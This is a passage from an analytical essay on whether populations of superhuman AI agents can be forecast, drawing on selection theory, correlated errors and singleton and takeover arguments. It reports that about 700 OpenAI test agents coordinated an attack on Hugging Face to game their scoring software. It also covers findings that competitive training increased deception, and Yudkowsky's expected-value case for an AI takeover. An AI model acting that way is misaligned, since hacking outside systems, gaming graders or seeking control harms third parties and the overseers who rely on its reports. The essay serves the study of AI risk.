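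This forecast is about one agent's choice and doesn't involve selection. Combining it with Bostrom's reasoning raises a problem, because an agent that is satisfied with little has less reason to copy itself. If many types compete, such agents become rare unless someone keeps making them.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the most direct forecast. He compared it to predicting eclipses without a full understanding of gravity. One need not know how future AI systems work in order to ask whether they will meet the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection:

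- Variation: Hendrycks expected armies, companies and individuals to want different systems.
- Retention: exact copying passes on a system's traits, and so, less exactly, does training a new system with an old one's data and methods.
- Differential fitness: buyers adopt more of the systems that are accurate or cheap, and fewer of those that are easy to do without.

He then argued that the winners would tend to be selfish. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another just tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has all the first one's options and a few more. On average it should therefore earn more, and its design should spread. People are also more likely to switch off a system they can easily remove than one their daily operations depend on.

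Hendrycks also considered why selection sometimes produces generosity. Animals help those who can return the favour, those who share their genes, and members of their own group. He expected the same mechanisms to produce cooperation among AI systems but not towards humans, who would have little to offer in return and almost no information in common with them.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without any intent. If selfishness only means spreading one's own information, it is almost a tautology that selection favours it. Hendrycks also claims that the traits that spread AI systems will usually harm people, which depends on who decides what spreads. If customers can tell an honest system from a deceptive one and pay more for honesty, selection favours honesty. Hendrycks thinks they often cannot tell, and that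 a system that only appears useful sells as well as one that is. His evidence is mostly historical. Developers moved from chess programs with rules that anyone could inspect to networks that nobody fully understands, because the networks performed better. This gives his claim some support, since it shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that they would accept an agent that they knew was cheating them.

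He also argued that in a world of many competing agents, an AI system obsessed with making paperclips would do badly against rivals without the obsession. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the case for selection and predicts that competition will produce an ecosystem of AI systems that humans may struggle to control.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Sixteen years before Hendrycks, Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) used Price's equation to argue that selection is often too weak to matter. He was answering Perry Metzger, who held that natural selection will never end as long as resources are limited and competing actors pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky thought Metzger's argument ignored how much selection there would be.

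Corporations compete, die and sometimes found subsidiaries, but a subsidiary may not resemble its parent much, since the parent cannot copy its chief executive. Suppose selection raises some trait by one point in each generation, and copying then loses half of the accumulated gain. The total gain is 0.5 points after one generation, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it never reaches 1. With exact copying, the gain after a hundred generations would be 100 points. DNA comes close to exact copying, with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has time to spread through a species in about 768 generations, and other genes can then build on it. Yudkowsky estimated that corporations have had ten generations at most.

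Yudkowsky accepted that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but he thought that people design the complicated parts of a company and bankruptcy only selects among the designs. The night sky likewise contains fewer of the stars that explode young, but later stars do not inherit the traits of those that lasted, so nobody expects stars to develop complex structures for burning longer. Choosing the better half of a set of designs takes one bit of information, and choosing one design out of 1,024 takes ten. Yudkowsky estimated that a company's design could contain thousands of bits, of which bankruptcy accounted for a handful.

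Yudkowsky's second case was a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. The Foresight Institute, which promotes such technology, had proposed encrypting the building instructions so that a single wrong bit would scramble them all and a faulty copy could not pass on its fault. He imagined an error that encryption would not stop, in which a machine with a clumsy arm builds others with the same clumsy arm. If the faulty machines copied themselves every 999.99999 seconds and the rest every 1,000, the fault would correlate perfectly with faster copying. But selection in Price's equation depends on the covariance, which is tiny, and the faulty type would take about 21,000 years to go from 1 per cent of the population to half. Machines that double every 1,000 seconds would run out of atoms in the visible universe in just over three days. After that, selection stops unless new machines keep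 replacing old ones.

Yudkowsky's conclusion was about complex adaptations, which require a population with plenty of variation, inheritance that stays accurate over many generations, a lasting link between the trait and the number of copies, and constant replacement of a good part of its members. One reader replied in the comments that a single step of selection can be enough to matter. If people build self-copying machines with a brake that stops them after a while, and the brake fails in one machine, that machine's descendants could soon outnumber all the others, even though selection would not have designed anything.

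When the type in the example grows from 1 per cent to half of the population, selection supplies fewer than six bits of information. That is far too little to produce an eye, but enough to determine which of two existing kinds of agent runs most of the world's computers. Forecasts based on selection are therefore more reliable for simple traits that already exist, such as a readiness to multiply, than for elaborate ones. The elaborate traits of superhuman agents will come mostly from their designers, who may be the agents themselves.

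### Exact copies, foresight and imitation

AI systems meet one of Yudkowsky's conditions better than any organism, because a computer can copy a file a million times without error. Exact copying preserves differences between types but creates no new ones, so selection uses up the variation it depends on. Suppose ten types start with equal numbers and grow by 1, 2, 3, up to 10 per cent a month. Over four years, the average growth rate rises from 5.5 per cent to about 8.3 per cent a month, and the fastest type comes to make up 36 per cent of the agents. The average can approach 10 per cent but never pass it, because copying doesn't produce a faster type.

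In practice people keep adding variation by training new versions, adapting old ones to particular jobs and giving each agent different instructions. Hendrycks argues that their choices are part of the selection process, since a developer who picks the more competitive version gets the same result as selection would have produced. This seems right where competition is fierce, so a forecaster may learn more from what buyers pay for than from the agents' inner workings.

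Superhuman agents might foresee where selection is heading and agree to stop it. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could do this, but says it would have to be unprecedented. An incomplete agreement would achieve little. If 99.9 per cent of agents limit their copying and the other 0.1 per cent grow 10 per cent a month faster, the holdouts reach half the population in about six years, only two years later than if they had started at 1 per cent. To last, an agreement must remove the holdouts' advantage, for example by charging fast growers more for electricity, and someone must be able to enforce that charge.

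An agent can also change its own behavior in response to selection. One that loves music but expects a long race could spend nothing on music until the race is over. Until then, it would multiply as fast as an agent that loves nothing, and an observer could not tell the two apart. Selection may therefore remove the spending without removing the love of music, which weakens Bostrom's forecast. A forecaster who relied on selection would be right about how agents behave during the race but might be badly wrong about what they do after it. However, the agents who wait must be confident that the race will end and that none of their copies will change their minds before it does.

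When agents can copy each other, a trait can spread even if the agents that first had it do not. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome and was retired in 2022, but by then Microsoft was offering a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. A forecaster would have been right to predict that Chrome's design would spread, but wrong to predict that only Google would survive. If rivals need a year to copy a type with a 10 per cent advantage, the type's own share stops near 3 per cent while its method spreads to everyone. Forecasts based on selection should therefore specify whether they are about designs, agents or owners.

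### Selection experiments with AI systems

Researchers have begun to run selection on AI systems deliberately. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started with a single coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked agents from a growing archive, had them rewrite parts of their own code, and tested the results on real faults in software projects. It favoured high scorers as parents but kept weaker agents too, in case a later change made them useful. The underlying language model stayed the same, so only the program around it could evolve. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Comparison runs did less well when they kept no archive or when the agent that wrote the changes never improved. A language model proposed each change for a reason, rather than by random mutation, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of designers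 who supply the complicated parts while selection picks among them.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether selection makes agents less generous. Twelve agents took turns giving some of their resources to another agent, which received twice the amount given. The richer half survived into the next generation, and new agents chose their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, while groups running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. Levels of cooperation also differed between runs of the same model. A forecaster who knew only the selection rule therefore could not have predicted how cooperative a group would become. The result does not contradict Hendrycks, who expected AI systems to cooperate with one another and exclude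 humans, because the game included no humans.

*Moloch's Bargain* by Batu El and James Zou (2025) offers closer evidence for his claim about deception. They had two small language models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model simulated audiences that chose the ones they liked best, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. In sales, a gain of 6.3 per cent came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, though that increase is smaller in absolute terms if disinformation was rare to begin with. Deception increased even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

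Hendrycks would predict this, since nobody asked for deception and the training rewarded only success. But the simulated customers read a pitch, made a choice and never found out whether the product worked. Real customers sometimes find out, and if they then stop buying, the covariance between deception and sales could become negative.

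## Populations whose members are few, large or alike

Selection tends to leave a population with fewer types than it started with, and the winners may all be copies of one design. Copies tend to go wrong together, so a forecaster cannot count on their deviations to cancel. A population of millions can therefore fluctuate as much as a population of ten long before any single agent takes control.

### How a weak correlation shrinks a crowd

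Correlation is the degree to which agents deviate from the average in the same direction at the same time. It is 0 if their deviations are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Suppose n agents each have a standard deviation of σ, and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their total is n variances of σ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², because each agent pairs with n − 1 others. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

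σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If n agents each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. If ρ is 0, this is σ²/n, the same as for independent agents. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many agents join.

The effective number is how many independent agents would give an equally stable average. Since m independent agents give a variance of σ²/m, the effective number is

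n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,200 agents with a correlation ρ of 0.1 between them, the effective number of independent agents is 1,200 / 120.9, or about 9.9. Their average fluctuates about as much as that of ten independent agents, and about 11 times as much as that of 1,200 independent ones. Adding agents hardly reduces the fluctuation, since the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

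| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,200 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even a tiny correlation can make the total for a large population much less predictable. The insurer with 100,000 independent policyholders expected 1,000 deaths, give or take 31. Suppose instead that mild and bad years are equally common, and that everyone's risk of death is 0.7 per cent in a mild year and 1.3 per cent in a bad one. The correlation between two policyholders' deaths is then about 0.0009. But the insurer will see roughly 700 deaths or roughly 1,300, and almost never 1,000. The death rate among its 100,000 policyholders will vary about as much as it would among 1,100 independent ones.

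If the insurer can tell in January which kind of year it will be, it can again predict deaths accurately, at either about 700 give or take 26 or about 1,300 give or take 36. Finding the shared cause therefore improves the forecast far more than signing up more customers.

A correlation of 0.1 is hard to see. Knowing how one agent deviated removes only one per cent of the variance in another's behaviour. Looking at a single group doesn't reveal the correlation either, because a shared cause that pushes every agent up by the same amount leaves the differences between them about the same. A forecaster who estimates the likely error from those differences will get a figure more than ten times too small.

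Dividing the variance of a single agent by the variance of the group average gives the effective number of independent agents, without comparing pairs. To estimate the variance of the average, a forecaster has to observe many separate groups, or one group over many periods. Twenty groups would give an estimate accurate to within about a third. The method also works when some pairs are more correlated than others, because the formula then uses the average correlation over all pairs.

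Correlation between agents can also be slightly negative, which makes a total steadier than it would be if they were independent. When 1,000 agents trade a fixed total amount of money among themselves, as in the gas model, the correlation between any two agents' holdings is −1/999.

### Firms too large to cancel out

Economists used to argue that the ups and downs of individual firms cancel out across a large economy. A large American firm's growth typically varies by about 12 per cent a year. In an economy of a million equal, independent firms, total output growth would vary by a thousandth of that, or 0.012 per cent. Actual output growth varies by around 1 per cent, so economists usually looked for causes that affected every firm at once.

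Gabaix pointed out in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011) that the argument fails if firm sizes are very unequal. The sizes of American firms roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size, and so on. Among a million such firms, the largest produces about 7 per cent of the total.

The variation in total output is one firm's variation multiplied by h, the square root of the sum of the firms' squared shares of output. For a million equal firms, h is 0.1 per cent. In Gabaix's simulations of a million firms with sizes drawn from a Zipf distribution, the median h was 12 per cent. If each firm's output varies by about 12 per cent, total output then varies by about 1.4 per cent. The effective number of firms is 1/h², so the total output of these million firms varies as much as that of about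 70 equal ones.

Under Zipf's law, the variation shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N, where N is the number of firms, so going from one million firms to 100 million cuts it by only a quarter. With equal-sized firms, the same increase would cut it tenfold. The largest firm grows along with the economy but doesn't become steadier as it grows. Gabaix notes that if Walmart doubles its number of shops, the new ones share whatever luck or bad management affects the old ones.

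To test the idea, Gabaix took the 100 largest American firms outside energy and finance in each year from 1951 to 2008. He measured each firm's growth in sales per employee, subtracted the average for the group or the firm's industry, and multiplied the remainder by the firm's sales as a share of national output. Each year's sum of these figures accounted for about a third of the variation in the growth of output per person, or from a quarter to nearly half depending on the version of the calculation.

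A single large firm can affect the growth of a whole economy. In 1970 a ten-week strike hit General Motors, whose sales had been 2.47 per cent of national output the year before. Its sales per employee fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of its industry, a direct loss of 0.49 per cent of output. Gabaix estimates that the total effect on the economy is about three times the direct effect once other firms and workers adjust, so the strike could explain half of that year's three-percentage-point shortfall in growth.

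He calls these results provisional. Subtracting an average removes a shared shock only if the shock affects all the firms in the group equally. If a fall in consumer confidence hurts General Motors more than other carmakers, the method will wrongly count the extra loss as a shock specific to General Motors. The arithmetic about unequal sizes doesn't have this weakness, and it fits the finding of di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) that shocks to large firms help explain why output is more volatile in smaller countries and in those more open to trade.

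A forecaster of superhuman agents would also need each member's share of whatever the forecast is about, such as computing power or sales. The effective number of members is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so one member with a share s keeps it below 1/s², no matter how many others there are. A member with 10 per cent caps it at 100, and one with 30 per cent caps it at about 11. The forecaster should assign shares to whoever makes the decisions, so a million copies that get the same instructions from one owner count as one large member.

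Unequal sizes and correlation together reduce the effective number of members more than either does alone. If every pair has correlation ρ, the effective number is 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)h²). Gabaix's million Zipf firms would count as about nine if every pair also had a correlation of 0.1.

When a few members are large enough to affect the total, forecasters usually predict each of those separately and average the rest. Analysts do this for General Motors by reading its union contracts. The method would work less well for superhuman agents because it requires predicting individual agents, which the forecaster was trying to avoid.

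### Leaders who died in office

An agent's share of output measures its size but not its power. A president produces almost none of a country's output but may still decide who can own a farm. Historians have long disagreed about whether such people change much themselves or whether larger forces cause most of the changes credited to them.

Comparing growth under different leaders doesn't settle whether leaders affect growth, because the economy also affects who is in office. Voters dismiss governments in recessions, and coups are less common when growth is high. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) therefore excluded assassinations and looked only at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. Their records covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, and they had usable growth figures from before and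 after 57 of the deaths.

For each leader's death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, skipping the year of the death. They then tested whether the changes, up or down, were larger than usual for that country. Annual growth in these countries has a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so two five-year averages typically differ by about 3.8 points by chance. Around the 57 deaths, the typical difference was about 4.3 points. Jones and Olken attribute the excess to the difference between the old leader and the new one. On that basis, a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 points to growth every year, which makes a country 16 per cent richer after a decade.

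The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero, but some countries did much better and others much worse. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. When a leader dies, a forecaster should therefore keep the same central forecast and widen the range around it.

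The effect came from autocracies. The same calculation gives 2.1 points of growth per standard deviation of leader quality among 29 autocrats, while Jones and Olken detected no effect among 22 leaders of democracies. They found a strong effect among nine autocrats who ruled without political parties and none among 15 whose countries had parties. This fits the explanation that parties, courts and parliaments limit what one person can do.

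These samples are small. If leaders made no difference, changes as large as those around the 57 deaths would still turn up about 6 per cent of the time on one of the two statistical tests and 2 per cent on the other. As a check, Jones and Olken moved all the dates five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared, which is reassuring. The finding about democracies is less certain, because 22 cases could easily be too few to reveal a modest effect, and two other ways of classifying countries gave some signs of one.

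To apply this to superhuman agents, a forecaster would have to find out what each agent can decide without anyone else's consent. An agent that allocates chips in a data centre might own and earn nothing, and so not appear in any table of market shares, yet a change in how it allocates them could alter the output of every agent running there. The forecaster would need to know who can overrule such an agent, how quickly, and what happens to its powers when someone replaces it.

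### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests the common assumption that buying language models from several companies protects users against shared errors. It uses two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, run by Stanford, had answers from 71 models, and the other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had answers from 349. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

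| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more alike. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any direct link between them. Counting suppliers would have overstated how different these two models were.

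Accurate models may look alike partly because of the tests. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Hard questions may also have one wrong option that all models tend to choose.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation about 20 per cent got none, roughly the share expected if there were only five or six independent firms. Some of this difference is legitimate, since unsuitable applicants should do badly everywhere.

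The models were even more alike in a comparison of forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of three models, GPT-4o, a version of Claude and a version of Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the formula the three count as 1.2 independent forecasters, and a million such models would count as 1.3. For people, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, so a large crowd would count as between three and ten.

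That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Two perfect forecasters who both give a 70 per cent chance to events that happen seven times in ten would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, although neither had forecast badly. Some of the 0.77 must come from uncertainty in the questions themselves. The human range comes from earlier work, so a fair test would put the same questions to people and models.

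Asking more models helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If 15 models each answered 80 per cent of questions correctly and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 real models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the mistaken models often outvoted the rest. Weaker models in the panel may also have lowered the majority's score.

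These agreement rates cannot be used directly in the formula for the effective number. The formula uses a correlation, and picking the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time is not a correlation of 0.6. A correlation measured on exam questions also may not hold for decisions about what to buy or whom to trust.

Likeness also helps forecasters. If a million agents are copies of one model, anyone who can test a single copy in the right conditions learns something about all of them. The average can then shift unexpectedly only through causes the tester didn't think of, such as a software update that reaches every copy on the same night. So a forecaster should find out how many distinct models a population contains, and then look for events that would affect all the copies at once, though identifying those events would be the hard part with superhuman agents.

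### Seven hundred agents in three days

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found in six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test and intended them to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a message on a shared board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents, the vast majority of those then using the board, had joined the attack. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

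Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected something much smaller, either a few agents acting separately or one agent that had created several helpers.

Many of the agents had the same problem. Their tasks were unintentionally impossible, and they wanted the scoring software to pass them anyway. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how that software worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a short summary that one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and that hundreds were using it within hours. The early agents thus gave the others a working method as well as an example, whereas a committed minority in a naming game can offer only an example.

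One agent also acted as an organizer. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it, though the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. By the rule for large members, one agent sending a tenth of the assignments would be enough to keep the effective number below 100.

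The agents were also alike, since most of the activity came from a single unreleased OpenAI model. Greenblatt estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

If each of the 1,200 agents that used the board had decided independently, with a 58 per cent chance of joining, the expected number of joiners would be about 700, with a standard deviation of 17. A correlation of 0.1 between their decisions would raise the standard deviation to about 190. One incident is not enough to determine the actual correlation. The 58 per cent also depends on which agents are counted, since 700 is more than half of those that used the board but less than 4 per cent of those OpenAI launched.

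Persuasion was only part of the reason for the spread. Many agents joined because OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity dropped when a large share of two batches stopped early on the 12th, for reasons the investigators don't know. The counts are approximate because a small part of the communication was missing from the data and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

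Anyone who wants to predict how many agents will join the next such project should measure how the chance of joining rises with the number who have already joined, as Baumann and Starnini did for political posts. They should also find out how many agents can reach one another and how many new ones will arrive while the project lasts. Testing 12,000 agents one at a time would do little to predict the number who join, because none of them would have anyone to follow. Ten separate trials of 1,200 agents each would use the same number of agents and show how much the number who join varies between trials.

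## A single agent that decides the outcome

If one agent had handed out every task on the message board in July 2026, and could have shut down any agent that refused, an investigator would have needed to know only what that agent wanted, not how joining spreads through a crowd. People who doubt that populations of superhuman agents will be predictable often expect the world to end up like this, with one decision-maker whose choices outweigh everyone else's.

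Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which began to appear in 1942, are the usual illustration. Their hero, Hari Seldon, invents psychohistory, a mathematical science that forecasts the behaviour of very large populations but not of single people, much as physicists can forecast the behaviour of a gas but not of a single molecule. It works only if the population is huge and its members don't know the forecast, since they might react to it. Seldon forecasts centuries of history for a colony called the Foundation and leaves recordings for the colonists to play at each crisis. The forecast fails when the Mule, a mutant who can change people's emotions, turns enemy commanders into loyal followers. By the time the colonists play the next recording, the Mule is already attacking, but Seldon explains a civil war that has not happened.

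The Mule is one powerful person who makes vast numbers of people deviate in the same direction at once, so the effective number of independent people falls sharply. Seldon had also never considered that such a person might exist. Asimov later revealed that a hidden group of psychologists, the Second Foundation, was nudging history back towards Seldon's plan. The forecast therefore came true partly because capable people worked to fulfil it, a cause that doesn't depend on the size of the population.

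### What a single ruler would change

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton by its single top agency, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A dictator, a machine or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. Even a moral code might qualify if it required people to favour those who followed it, which would give everyone a reason to join. A government that ruled the whole Earth would not qualify if an independent space colony lay within reach.

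A single agent that decides the outcome could override averaging, competitive prices and selection, for example by fixing the price of computing time or giving chips to agents that would otherwise have died out. It would still be bound by the limits on energy and computation.

A singleton need not use all its powers, however. Bostrom points out that it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its inhabitants would hardly notice.

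| Ground for a forecast | One agent runs everything | One agent enforces a few rules |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Fails, because all decisions have one source | Works for whatever the rules leave open |
| Competitive prices | Fail, because there are no rivals | Work, after allowing for taxes and quotas |
| Selection | Fails, because one agent decides what may multiply | Works within the limits set |
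| Energy and computation | Hold | Hold |

Forecasting a world under a few enforced rules would be like forecasting the economy of a country with a strong government. Supply and demand still set the price of strawberries, but the forecaster also has to know the law, which can change suddenly.

### From a lead to lasting control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one agent or group take control of the world. The objection to population forecasts needs such an advantage and a little more:

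1. One agent or coalition gets ahead of the others in some ability that matters.
2. The lead is so large that the others cannot stop it, even together.
3. The leader uses its advantage to take control.
4. The control lasts.

If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given that the steps before it happened, the whole chain has a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent for each step, it has a 6 per cent chance. These figures cover only one route to a singleton. Bostrom thought one might also form gradually, through treaties after a terrible war or because all advanced cultures came to share the same values. He considered it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. That trend is less steady than it looks, since the number of independent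 states has risen a great deal since 1945 as empires broke up. "Eventually" could also mean thousands of years, during which there might be only populations of competing agents to forecast.

How long a lead a project needs to decide the outcome depends on how fast it grows. *Superintelligence* argues that if the rise to superhuman ability takes hours or days, one project will probably be alone in front, while a rise over decades gives others time to catch up. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's output, so it must double about 20 times to match the rest of the world. If it doubles every week and rivals can copy its method after four weeks, it will have grown only 16-fold, and many of the rivals will start out richer. If it doubles every day with the same four-week lead, it will pass the rest of the world about a week before anyone can copy it.

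In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Anders Sandberg listed what the owner of a technology would need in order to dominate everyone else with it. The technology would have to be one that no other could stop, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing something similar, and able to detect the attempt. The owner would also have to be clearly willing to go through with it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

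Sandberg thought nuclear weapons had failed this test because the United States could not control their development worldwide. It had the only atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, well before most American analysts expected. The United States also never tried to rule the world in that time. *Superintelligence* suggests that people in such a position might hold back because they dislike risk, doubt that their colleagues would go along, or follow moral rules that forbid it. A superhuman agent might have none of these inhibitions, so American restraint is weak evidence about what such an agent would do.

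Sandberg doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field at once. As knowledge grows, a project needs specialists from more and more areas. A small group will lack some of them and would have to grow to include them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. This argument is weaker for agents that can copy themselves, because a million copies could each learn a different speciality.

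When a state stagnates, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its people an example to follow. None of this can happen to a singleton, so Bostrom thought one might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technology could prevent challenges from inside. The long record of fallen empires is therefore a poor guide to whether a singleton would last, since outsiders helped bring many of them down. But Bostrom also thought widespread cryptography might make it harder for a centralized singleton to form.

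### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could outrun the world

In 1998, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing on the Extropians list about the speed of growth. Yudkowsky had written that human researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. If computers as capable as humans did the research, the next doubling would take two years of their time, but only one year of ours because they would be running twice as fast. The doubling after that would take six months, then three, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

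In one of the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without making computers improve correspondingly faster. He also did not think that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate feedback, and that it left out the improvements in the quality of thought that he expected to matter most.

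Their disagreement is about how fast the problems get harder. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the gain in computer speed, and every doubling takes two years. If each takes 1.5 times as much work, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and infinitely many of them would take eight years in total. Physical limits would end the doublings, but a project that got anywhere near those limits while others were still at the start would have an overwhelming lead.

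The two men returned to the question in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI system's sudden rise in ability. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario they disputed. In it, a small team and its AI system start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in the system's design, and quickly pull away from everyone else.

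Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to build tools that help it improve its own tools. It would keep nearly all the improvements secret and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate an industry. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

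Yudkowsky replied that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzees' brains and a very similar design, yet humans are vastly more powerful. He inferred that small improvements in a mind can bring enormous gains, and asked what would happen if an AI system suddenly acquired a thousand times as much hardware. Engelbart's tools had not changed their users' brains, whereas an AI system could redesign its own mind.

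The chimpanzee comparison is Yudkowsky's best argument, but Hanson had already given another reading of it in 1998. He credited the human explosion to general language combined with many skills, which let innovations in tools and farming spread quickly from person to person. A single AI system might repeat the leap by itself if better brains caused it. But if humans made the leap as a population, by sharing innovations, an AI system working in secret would cut itself off from what made them successful. Better brains and sharing probably both contributed, and nobody knows in what proportion.

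Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead of its competitors. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if early wins help with later ones, and if the first to seize a resource can defend it with little effort. It shrinks if rivals can see what the winner is doing, share technical standards with it, or supply some of its parts. The ancestors of today's living things seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less unequal results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information, which leaks far more easily among people. He allowed for an exception in his own forecast, in which one group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough needed for brain emulation after computers had become very cheap.

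Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology. With the first, no project can win everything even if rivals share nothing. With the second, one project pulls ahead only if the others keep their discoveries to themselves, so a general fear of losing can cause the outcome people fear. With the third, a single discovery at the right moment gives one project the option of taking over, whatever agreements it has made. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second kind and AI to the third. To show how little time a project might need, he imagined a state one day ahead in building emulated researchers, in a world that already had advanced nanotechnology. Within an hour the emulations might run at 100,000 times human speed, and an hour later at a million times. They could then do about 2,500 years of thinking in the rest of the day.

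He expected most such agents to use the opportunity. An AI system indifferent to humans might value sharing its technology and trading at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000. If failure were worth nothing, it would gain on average by attempting a takeover whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent. Hanson accepted that an AI system that saw itself in a total war would fight. But he objected that almost any technology can look winner-take-all to people who expect others to treat it that way, so anyone claiming that AI is different needs a separate argument.

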